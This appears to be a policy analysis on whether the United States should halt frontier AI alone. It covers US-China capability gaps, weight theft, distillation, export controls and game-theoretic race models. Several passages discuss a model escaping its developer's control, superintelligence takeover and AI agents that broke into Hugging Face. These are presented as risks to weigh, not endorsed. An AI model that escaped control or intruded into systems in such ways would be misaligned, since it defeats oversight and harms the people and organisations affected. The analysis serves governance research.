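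Reported gaps of a few per cent between American and Chinese models are no use for planning a halt. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says Stanford's AI Index found the best models from the two countries 2.7% apart. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year. These figures can mislead because when models approach the top of a test, their scores bunch together however far apart they are elsewhere. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests.

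The estimated lead also depends on how scores are converted to months. Epoch AI's four-month gap for open-weight models was 8 points on its index. Epoch also reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

The difference probably comes from the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts from the day a closed model first reached the open model's score. By that method GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4, was 3.4 months behind. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the paper's index, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. The relevant figure for a halt is the time a rival needs to reach the best model available now, so the seven-month figure is more useful than the four-month one.

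The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general capability in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), before newer models pushed it down to ninth. It was much further behind on cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 software flaws, in which the best American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, so it already had some dangerous capability.

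Nearly all these comparisons leave out the models that developers keep in-house. With those models included, the American lead is probably longer than the published figures, unless Chinese developers hold back just as much.

Seven months is a reasonable working figure, but an official should check that a plan still makes sense at four.

### What a halt would cost

The main purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay was to secure the company's model weights and improve the new model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is about 12% of a 12-month lead and 23% of a six-month one.

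In the simplest calculation, the country that stops makes no progress while its rival continues at its usual speed, so each month of halt shortens the lead by a month.

| Lead before the halt | Share used by six weeks | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 2 months behind |
| 6 months | 23% | level |
| 7 months | 20% | 1 month ahead |
| 8 months | 17% | 2 months ahead |
| 12 months | 12% | 6 months ahead |

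A six-week national halt leaves the United States ahead in every row. A six-month halt could leave it anywhere from two months behind to six months ahead, depending on whose estimate is right. The estimates are too imprecise for anyone to promise that a six-month halt is safe.

To relax the assumptions, suppose the halted country still makes a fraction *f* of its normal progress and the rival moves at *c* times its normal pace. A halt of *H* months then shortens the lead by (*c* − *f*) × *H* months.

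If safety research continues, *f* is above zero, because researchers can still study existing models, improve their tools and prepare the next training run. If half of normal progress continued, a six-month halt would shorten a seven-month lead to four months. Nobody has measured *f*. If it is high because most capability research carries on under the name of safety work, the halt will shorten the lead only slightly, but it will also do little to slow the development of dangerous capabilities.

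If the rival copies an American model during the halt, *c* rises above one. At *c* = 1.5, a six-month halt would in theory let the rival gain nine months, more than enough to overcome a seven-month lead. But copying alone can't take a rival much beyond the model it copies. To get well ahead, Chinese developers would have to do the research that American developers had stopped doing.

### How the rival could catch up faster

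The worst case is theft of the model weights, because it could close the whole gap in a day, though the thief would still need chips to run the model and researchers to build the next one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government can steal weights from American companies and is already doing so. He offers no evidence for this suspicion. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused Anthropic's delay.

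A short halt can be a good way to protect a lead when the model might be stolen. Suppose a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, and halting for six weeks of security work would use up 1.4 months of it. The halt then saves more of the lead, on average, than it uses if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. It is hard for anyone outside the company to judge whether six weeks of work can achieve that.

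Distillation is a better-supported concern, although the public case still consists largely of official accusations. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of using it aggressively to extract capabilities from American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken this way, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

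The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks. This is plausible, since American developers block many cyber requests, and a model trained on their models' answers would have few good ones to learn from. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on that skill.

The effect of distillation depends on which stage the government halts. An order against release, like the June directive on Fable 5, also stops outsiders from collecting the model's answers. An order that stops the next training run but leaves the current model on sale gives outsiders more time to catch up with a model that isn't improving.

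Open-weight releases make a capability available to everyone at once. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help write software exploits in ten tests, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove whatever safeguards it has. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

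An American halt aimed at cyber misuse therefore provides a delay roughly as long as the cyber gap. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix their software. But UK AISI warns that defenders have less time as the gap narrows, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The House committee describes open-weight distribution as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. If so, Beijing would have a reason to keep publishing models while Americans paused.

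A developer could also move its work abroad. There is no public case of a frontier company doing this to escape a halt, and the halts so far have been too short to make it worthwhile. Researchers can change countries fairly quickly, but moving the data centres they need would take longer. A long national halt would be a better test of whether developers would leave, because other governments would have time to build data centres and recruit staff.

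Chinese developers have already used a milder version of this route by renting advanced chips that they could not legally buy. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that this loophole has now closed.

### Chips and export controls

Limits on chips slow the rival, which pushes *c* below one in the formula. Ahmed reports that the gap may widen to as much as nine months, citing export controls, American defences against distillation, DeepSeek's move to chips from China's Huawei and an alleged delay at Z.ai. An increase from seven months to nine would more than offset a six-week halt.

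Controls on compute do less to stop a rival from catching up than from taking the lead. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly a tenth as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that reaching a level others have already passed takes much less compute than getting there first.

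Congress is considering three bills that would tighten the controls. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, another would restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, a Bloomberg report, says lawmakers were negotiating at the end of November to add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. Amodei and OpenAI support the three bills.

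A ban on chip sales to China achieves little if a buyer in a third country can pass the chips on, and the tracking bill would make such smuggling easier to catch. Lawmakers are also questioning how well Nvidia complies with the existing rules, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to brief three House committees privately on 1 December. Wiblin expects that both parties in Congress would support stronger controls and more policing of smuggling.

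None of this would help much with a halt that began next month, because chips already in China keep working and a shortage takes time to slow the next generation of models. For the lead to be large enough to allow a long halt, a government would have to tighten the controls well before the halt began.

The usual objection is that controls push China to build its own chips. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, argues that Chinese companies are finding alternatives and adapting their models to domestic hardware, which "casts doubt" on the long-term stability of American dominance. He is convincing that American dominance is becoming less secure, but his evidence for how quickly is weaker, because his 3% gap comes from a single benchmark. DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips fits both views, since it may slow the company now and make it less dependent on American chips later. The immediate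 slowdown matters more for a halt of a few months, but a halt of several years would give China time to make the controls much less effective.

### When the leader speeds up

The calculations so far are based on both sides moving at a steady pace. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published evidence that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

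METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that number very uncertain. It said the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants. The data include three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

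Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and its companies now progress at twice the old pace. If China stays at the old pace, the lead grows by a month each month. A six-month halt would shrink the lead to one month, and the United States would need another six months to restore it to seven. That is a serious loss, because without the halt the lead would have grown to 13 months, but the country would recover.

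If Chinese developers also double their pace, they can cover seven months of progress in three and a half. Anthropic's six weeks would then be 40% of the lead instead of 20%. A six-month halt would leave the United States well behind, because China would make as much progress as it used to make in a year and would need only seven months' worth to catch up.

The public evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. If the doubling had already reached released models across the industry while China kept its old pace, the gap should have grown by nearly a month every month since October 2025. No published estimate shows growth close to that. Chinese developers may have sped up too, or the gains may still be confined to Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, favours the second explanation because the acceleration becomes clear only when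 unreleased models are counted. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

METR's result has weaknesses of its own. It covers one company, the index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, the theft of Anthropic's research methods could do more lasting damage to the lead than the theft of a single model.

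The finding also changes which stage of a halt slows a developer most. When AI assistance drives most of the speedup, barring the use of the newest model in research slows its developer even if training runs continue. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would impose this restriction. For a country with a seven-month lead, the wait is worthwhile only if people use it to find and fix faults they would otherwise have missed.

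### The same problem between American companies

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because, he wrote, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, the delay uses up nearly half of that lead. The race argument against halting is therefore stronger for a company that halts alone than for a country.

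The country loses much less of its lead than the company does. Suppose one American company leads a second by two months and China by seven. The first stops for six months while everyone else continues at the same pace. The second company passes it after two months and is four months ahead of it when the halt ends. But the second company is still five months ahead of China, so the national lead has fallen by only two months. As long as other companies keep working, a halt on one firm can't shrink the national lead by more than the gap between the country's first and second developers.

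This means that halting one dangerous model would do a government fairly little harm but could badly hurt the company concerned. Developers that expect to lose customers to a competitor have a reason to play down their test results. Amodei describes a related difficulty in his essay. He thinks Anthropic can best influence other companies to adopt safer practices when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

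Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Investors were also reacting to reports of a coming announcement about encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of the delay. OpenAI had recently delayed work of its own, which reduced what Anthropic stood to lose.

A rule that makes every American developer wait for the same period would largely remove the problem between companies, because their order would stay roughly the same. It would also remove the protection in the example above, since no second company would keep working while the first one stopped. The country's lead over China would then shrink by the full length of the halt.

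## When stopping alone is rational

A halt costs a country part of its lead, and officials have to weigh that loss against the danger the halt removes. The simplest comparison needs four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe
- *D* is the cost of falling behind the rival
- *r* is the probability of a catastrophe if both states continue
- *s* is the probability of a catastrophe if only the rival continues

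A state that continues faces an expected cost (cost multiplied by probability) of *r* × *C*. A state that pauses may still suffer a catastrophe from its rival's work, which costs it *s* × *C*. If no catastrophe comes, it has fallen behind, which adds (1 − *s*) × *D*. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

*r* − *s* > (1 − *s*) × *D*/*C*

The left side is the risk that the state removes by stopping. The right side is the harm from falling behind, expressed as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

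Suppose *r* is 0.20 and *s* is 0.12. These numbers are invented, but they fit the common worry that a state stopping alone removes less than half of the danger. The table gives expected losses as fractions of *C*.

| *D*/*C* | Cost of continuing | Cost of pausing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.164 | pause |
| 0.09 | 0.200 | 0.199 | about equal |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.296 | continue |

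The state should stop alone if falling behind is less than about one eleventh (0.08/0.88) as bad as the catastrophe, even though the rival keeps developing and most of the risk remains.

### The race argument as a special case

Premise 4 of the race argument, that the danger arrives anyway, amounts to the claim that *s* equals *r*. If so, the left side of the inequality is zero, and pausing is the worse choice whenever falling behind has any downside. A defender of the halt can answer this premise by showing that *s* is sufficiently below *r*, without showing that the rival would stop too.

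Whether stopping alone is rational depends on how the dangers combine. Suppose the state's own project would cause a catastrophe with probability *a*, and the rival's project would independently cause one with probability *b*. Then *s* is *b*, *r* is *a* + *b* − *ab*, and *b* cancels out of the inequality, leaving *a* > *D*/*C*. The state should therefore stop if its own project is too dangerous for what it would gain by continuing, however reckless the rival is.

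The result is different if only the first system to arrive matters. Many writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) assume this because the first such system could prevent any other from competing with it. If the state would finish first with probability *q*, stopping reduces the risk by *q* × (*a* − *b*), so it helps only if the state's own project is the more dangerous one.

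Stopping alone can increase the risk if the rival is less careful. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 10% risk while the rival's would carry a 20% risk. The overall risk is 13% if both continue and 20% if the state stops. This is a good argument against stopping, but it assumes that only the first system finished affects the outcome, and that the rival would be just as careless without a competitor.

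In a laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to how safely their opponent had just behaved. These findings suggest that a rival might take more care if the leader slowed down, but also that the state that paused might become reckless once its rival overtook it. The players were not governments, so this is only weak evidence about what Washington or Beijing would do.

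### How bad falling behind would be

Tests can help estimate *r* and *s*, but *D*/*C* is largely a political judgement. The physicist Arthur Compton treated *D*/*C* as close to zero when he discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

At the other extreme, a government might consider domination by a rival as bad as extinction. *D*/*C* is then 1, so the inequality requires *r* to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Such a government would never stop alone, whatever its auditors found. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear it could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control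 of AI.

Most proposed halts are far less extreme than either case. A six-week halt by a country seven months ahead leaves it in front, so *D* is small. But *C* may also be small. The risk of a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would justify giving up less than the risk of extinction would. A government could sensibly accept a six-week halt to prevent such a botnet but refuse a three-year one.

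### What the comparison leaves out

The inequality treats the halt as a single choice, although officials can extend it, end it or replace it with something milder. It understates the case for pausing because it omits safety work done during the halt, which would make the state's project less dangerous when it resumed. But it also overstates that case by omitting the medicines, revenue or defensive tools that the halted model might have provided.

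It also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Continuing at full speed could therefore raise *r*, an effect that supporters of racing tend to leave out.

The probabilities are guesses. An auditor's finding helps mainly by changing the estimate of *a*, the risk from the state's own model. If a test raised officials' estimate of that risk from 2% to 15%, they could have good reason to stop even if they had learned nothing new about China.

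### Three kinds of danger

The gap between *r* and *s* depends on what the model could do. The numbers below are again illustrative.

| Danger | *r* | *s* | Stop alone if *D*/*C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model escapes its developer's control | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The model helps criminals | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| The model gives a state military advantage | 0.20 | 0.20 | no positive value |

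A model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous because it is running, so stopping it removes that risk entirely. Another country's research doesn't make the model any safer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have done so if OpenAI had stopped them earlier, regardless of what Chinese developers were doing. A state therefore has a reason to stop that does not depend on what its rival does, though a high enough *D* can still outweigh that reason.

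There are two exceptions. If the rival has stolen or copied the model, it may have copied the fault too, which brings *s* closer to *r*. And if the model is close to superintelligence, it may be that only the first system matters.

Criminals can use any country's model, so a halt only delays them until a rival publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. With the numbers in the table, stopping alone makes sense only if falling behind is at most about a hundredth as bad as the attack, which probably rules out anything but a short halt.

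If the danger is military, the state mainly fears the rival's model. Stopping its own work leaves that threat in place, and may increase it if the state's model would have deterred an attack or helped defend against one. The race argument is strongest here. But military models can also go wrong, so a government cannot assume that a model is in this category just because the armed forces want it.

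### When both states choose

The analysis so far has assumed that the rival keeps developing. In reality the rival faces a similar choice, and what each state should do may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, sets out the possibilities in payoff tables.

The tables below use the earlier probabilities and set *C* at 100. The assumptions are that a state continuing alone gains whatever the other loses by falling behind, and that neither loses anything if both pause. Each cell lists the payoff to the state on the left first, then the rival's.

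With *D* at 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0, 0 | −29.6, 5.6 |
| **State continues** | 5.6, −29.6 | −20, −20 |

Continuing is better for the state whether the rival pauses (5.6 versus 0) or continues (−20 versus −29.6). The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and lose 20 each, although both would prefer to stop together. A promise to stop is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

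With *D* at 12, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together, but only a rabbit alone:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0, 0 | −22.6, −1.4 |
| **State continues** | −1.4, −22.6 | −20, −20 |

Now the state does best by matching its rival. There are two Nash equilibria, both states pausing and both continuing, because in each case neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Both prefer the pause, but each needs some assurance that the other will keep to it.

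When *D* is 5, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does. In this example, that holds while *D*/*C* is below about 0.09. The game is a stag hunt between about 0.09 and about 0.14, and a prisoner's dilemma above that.

If *s* equals *r*, as the race argument claims, stopping alone is never rational. But when both are 0.20, the game remains a stag hunt up to a *D*/*C* of 0.25. So someone who fully accepts the case against a unilateral pause may still have good reason to want a multilateral one.

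### The security dilemma

A state in a stag hunt has to guess what its rival will do. With *D* at 12, the expected costs are:

| Chance that the rival pauses | Cost of pausing | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 64% | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 11.3 | 10.7 |

If the state is less than 64% confident that its rival will pause, it should continue. The rival then sees it continuing and becomes less confident that it will pause. In this way, a security dilemma can turn a stag hunt into a race even if neither state wants an advantage. The steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel threatened, and the other responds in kind.

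The problem is worst when defensive and offensive capabilities look alike, as they often do in AI. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find the same flaws in a rival's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that its abilities can't be measured precisely. A government could reduce its research and still look to other countries as if it were preparing to win.

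### Telling the games apart

Racing alone doesn't show which game two states are playing, because both continuing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt. A state that continues even when it is confident that its rival has stopped is probably in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that stops under the same condition is in a stag hunt.

Officials who can't wait for that test can look for evidence of what each government believes about the danger and the value of getting ahead. A government that accepts burdensome restrictions on its own developers probably takes the danger seriously. How long past leads have lasted also matters, because an advantage that disappears within months is less tempting than a permanent one.

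*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that a state can have reason not to build superintelligence even if its rival has agreed not to build it. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma because "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If a state builds superintelligence alone, the result is either victory or doom, so it should refrain if the probability of doom is greater than *W*/(*W* + *X*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *X* is how bad doom would be. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

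The harm of losing the race doesn't appear in this formula because the formula covers only the case where the rival refrains from building, and losing matters only if the rival builds. So Ash may be right about how terrible losing would be and still be wrong that no agreement could hold.

A commenter on the post points out that leaders may value winning more than their citizens do. A ruler who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing might accept a risk that his citizens would refuse. This is a serious problem for any model that treats a state as one person, and better estimates of the danger would not solve it.

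### Formal models of the race

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

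A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each must weigh a better chance of winning against added danger. If a team cuts its safety level *z* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. Winning is worth *z* × *e* more to the team than letting another team win, where *e* is the hostility between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The two effects balance at *z* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), and if that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more hostility,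 and rises as skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities increases the danger in this model. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts corners to stay ahead. By the same reasoning, publishing accurate estimates of the gap between the United States and China could make matters worse. The result concerns only knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against checking whether a rival has kept a promise to stop.

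When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety. The leader uses its lead to take precautions, much as Amodei proposes. But teams in the model can't leave the race, so the model can't show when stopping altogether would be rational. It also excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

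Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of patent races, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the choice to one inequality in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most important tasks. Each chooses a careful pace or a fast, risky one. The first to finish receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country goes fast, the careful one still finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either goes fast, both lose *k*.

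The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *k*, the harm from the shared danger. With *A* at 100, *B* at 40 and *x* at 0.3, the product is 12. If *k* is less than 12, both countries go fast. If *k* is more than 12, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, and a mutual slowdown can last.

In this model, a country never gains by developing carefully against a fast rival, because the model assumes that one fast country is enough to cause the full shared harm (*s* = *r*). Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and note that the strategies could change if two fast countries were more dangerous than one.

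They also model a race that runs over many rounds, with AGI possible in each. Countries then have more reason to keep cooperating if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development earns more ordinary income from AI in the meantime. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly concludes that cooperation could become possible when the model includes risks that accumulate over time.

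In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) accept that stopping alone can be rational. They assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing carries no such risk but makes winning less likely. They then calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of a safe victory, for a state to prefer pausing.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that a state should pause alongside its rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival keeps racing, the threshold rises to about 8.9 times. Between these thresholds the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does better to pause only if the other does.

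A lead changes this considerably. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. It should stop alone once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The state behind won't join the pause until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those ratios, stopping is still the right choice for the leader itself, even though its rival keeps developing, as opponents of a unilateral pause fear.

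However, a "pause" in this model is closer to a slowdown, because the paused state can still win. In the example, the leader wins about 62% of the time when it pauses and its rival races. The leader would have much less reason to stop completely on its own. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The formulas are easy to check, but the 15% comes from surveys of experts who disagree widely.

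### *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and argues that if they hold, racing is extremely dangerous. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

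The race could start a war. A government that expects another state's AI project to make its own nuclear deterrent useless has reason to attack that state's data centres before the project is finished. The builder could avoid this if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. The builder could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard with something so large. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

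Winning the race could be as dangerous as losing it. A system able to defeat every army could also kill its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very fast to give anyone a decisive advantage, and that is when methods of control are least likely to keep up. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy they had set out to protect.

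Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint against a racing rival 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will, compared with 64% in the earlier stag hunt table. Katzke and Futerman chose their numbers to illustrate the argument, so the conclusion depends on whether the dangers are really that large compared with the prize.

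The best reply to Katzke and Futerman draws on the inequality from Abraham and colleagues, who cite their paper but don't try to refute it. A decisive military advantage increases both the danger of a race and the value of winning it, so assuming such an advantage doesn't by itself show which is greater. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a government that thought it very unlikely could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

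They can answer that a state concerned only with survival has little use for winning the AI race, and competes only because it fears that someone else will win. That answer works for a government driven by fear but not for one that wants to dominate, and "whoever wins AI, wins" sounds at least partly like a wish to dominate.

The danger of war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out war, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

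Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States should race to build a healthy lead instead of holding back early, then "cash in" part of that lead on safety when the danger is greatest. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. The second assumption looks weak while the president rejects calls to slow down.

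Even if *The Manhattan Trap* is right, it supports stopping together much more than stopping alone. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, a state that cares only about its own survival would build it. That state should hold back only if it thinks the chance of China going ahead is below 10%.

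## Whether China would keep going

Premise 2 of the race argument is that the rival continues. Nobody has been able to test this forecast for China, because the United States has never stopped its frontier developers. ChinaTalk predicts that Chinese developers would slow down without American models to follow, but that prediction is only about their speed. The Chinese government decides whether they may continue at all, and the evidence on what it would decide comes from Chinese law, official statements and the record of talks with Washington.

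### What Chinese officials can stop

China began pre-release checks of AI services in August 2023, three years before the Anthropic order. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect that month, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

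The assessment mainly covers content. The technical standard behind it requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They set some rules for training data, but a developer needs no permission to start a training run or to use the finished model in-house. Publishing a model's weights on a foreign website arguably falls outside the measures too, which is a large gap because China's best models are often open-weight.

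Chinese rules delayed the public release of Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, for example, by five months without stopping the research. Baidu presented the chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until regulators cleared it at the end of August. In June, while waiting for clearance, the company announced a stronger version of the underlying model.

Separate rules on services that imitate a person in conversation took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom humanlike agents because of the rules. So Chinese officials can get large companies to withdraw a product, though these rules also cover only services, not model training.

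China's AI safety governance framework is the document that comes closest to addressing the dangers in this dispute. Its third edition, published in September 2026, covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). But the framework is only guidance, so developers are not required to follow it.

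| Instrument | Binding | Reach | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing (2023) | yes | services for the public in mainland China | no |
| Rules on human-like services (2026) | yes | public services that imitate a person | no |
| AI safety governance framework (third edition, 2026) | no | development as well as use | no, it only gives advice |

Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told reporters that Beijing writes its AI rules step by step and that this year it moved from regulating what AI says to regulating what AI does. If that continues, Beijing could issue a binding rule on agents or frontier training.

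The written rules probably understate Beijing's power. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects almost overnight and wiped out most of a large industry. Chinese developers have little chance of fighting such an order in court. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia argues that this central authority may help China respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. Wang is more doubtful and thinks neither government is prepared for a real loss of control.

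China could therefore stop a model if its leaders wanted to, but no rule would require them to follow the United States in stopping one. Chinese developers would almost certainly keep working during a short American halt.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Amodei acknowledged in September that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

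Su was blunter than the ministry about the refusal, telling reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. In his view, Beijing regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty and won't endanger it after spending years narrowing the gap.

Amodei's essay gave Beijing grounds for distrust. He wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible, and he still supported export controls on advanced chips. The News International notes that some analysts already see those controls as a slowdown forced on China alone. On these terms, China would be agreeing to stay behind. The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are based on the assumption that neither side loses anything if both pause. A Chinese official could reasonably say that this plan does not meet that assumption.

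The ministry was reacting to the head of an American company who also wants to restrict China's chips. Its response does not show how Beijing would answer a US government offer that treated both countries alike, though supporters of the race argument can take it as confirmation that China will not slow down. Such an offer seems unlikely while Trump rejects global rules for AI.

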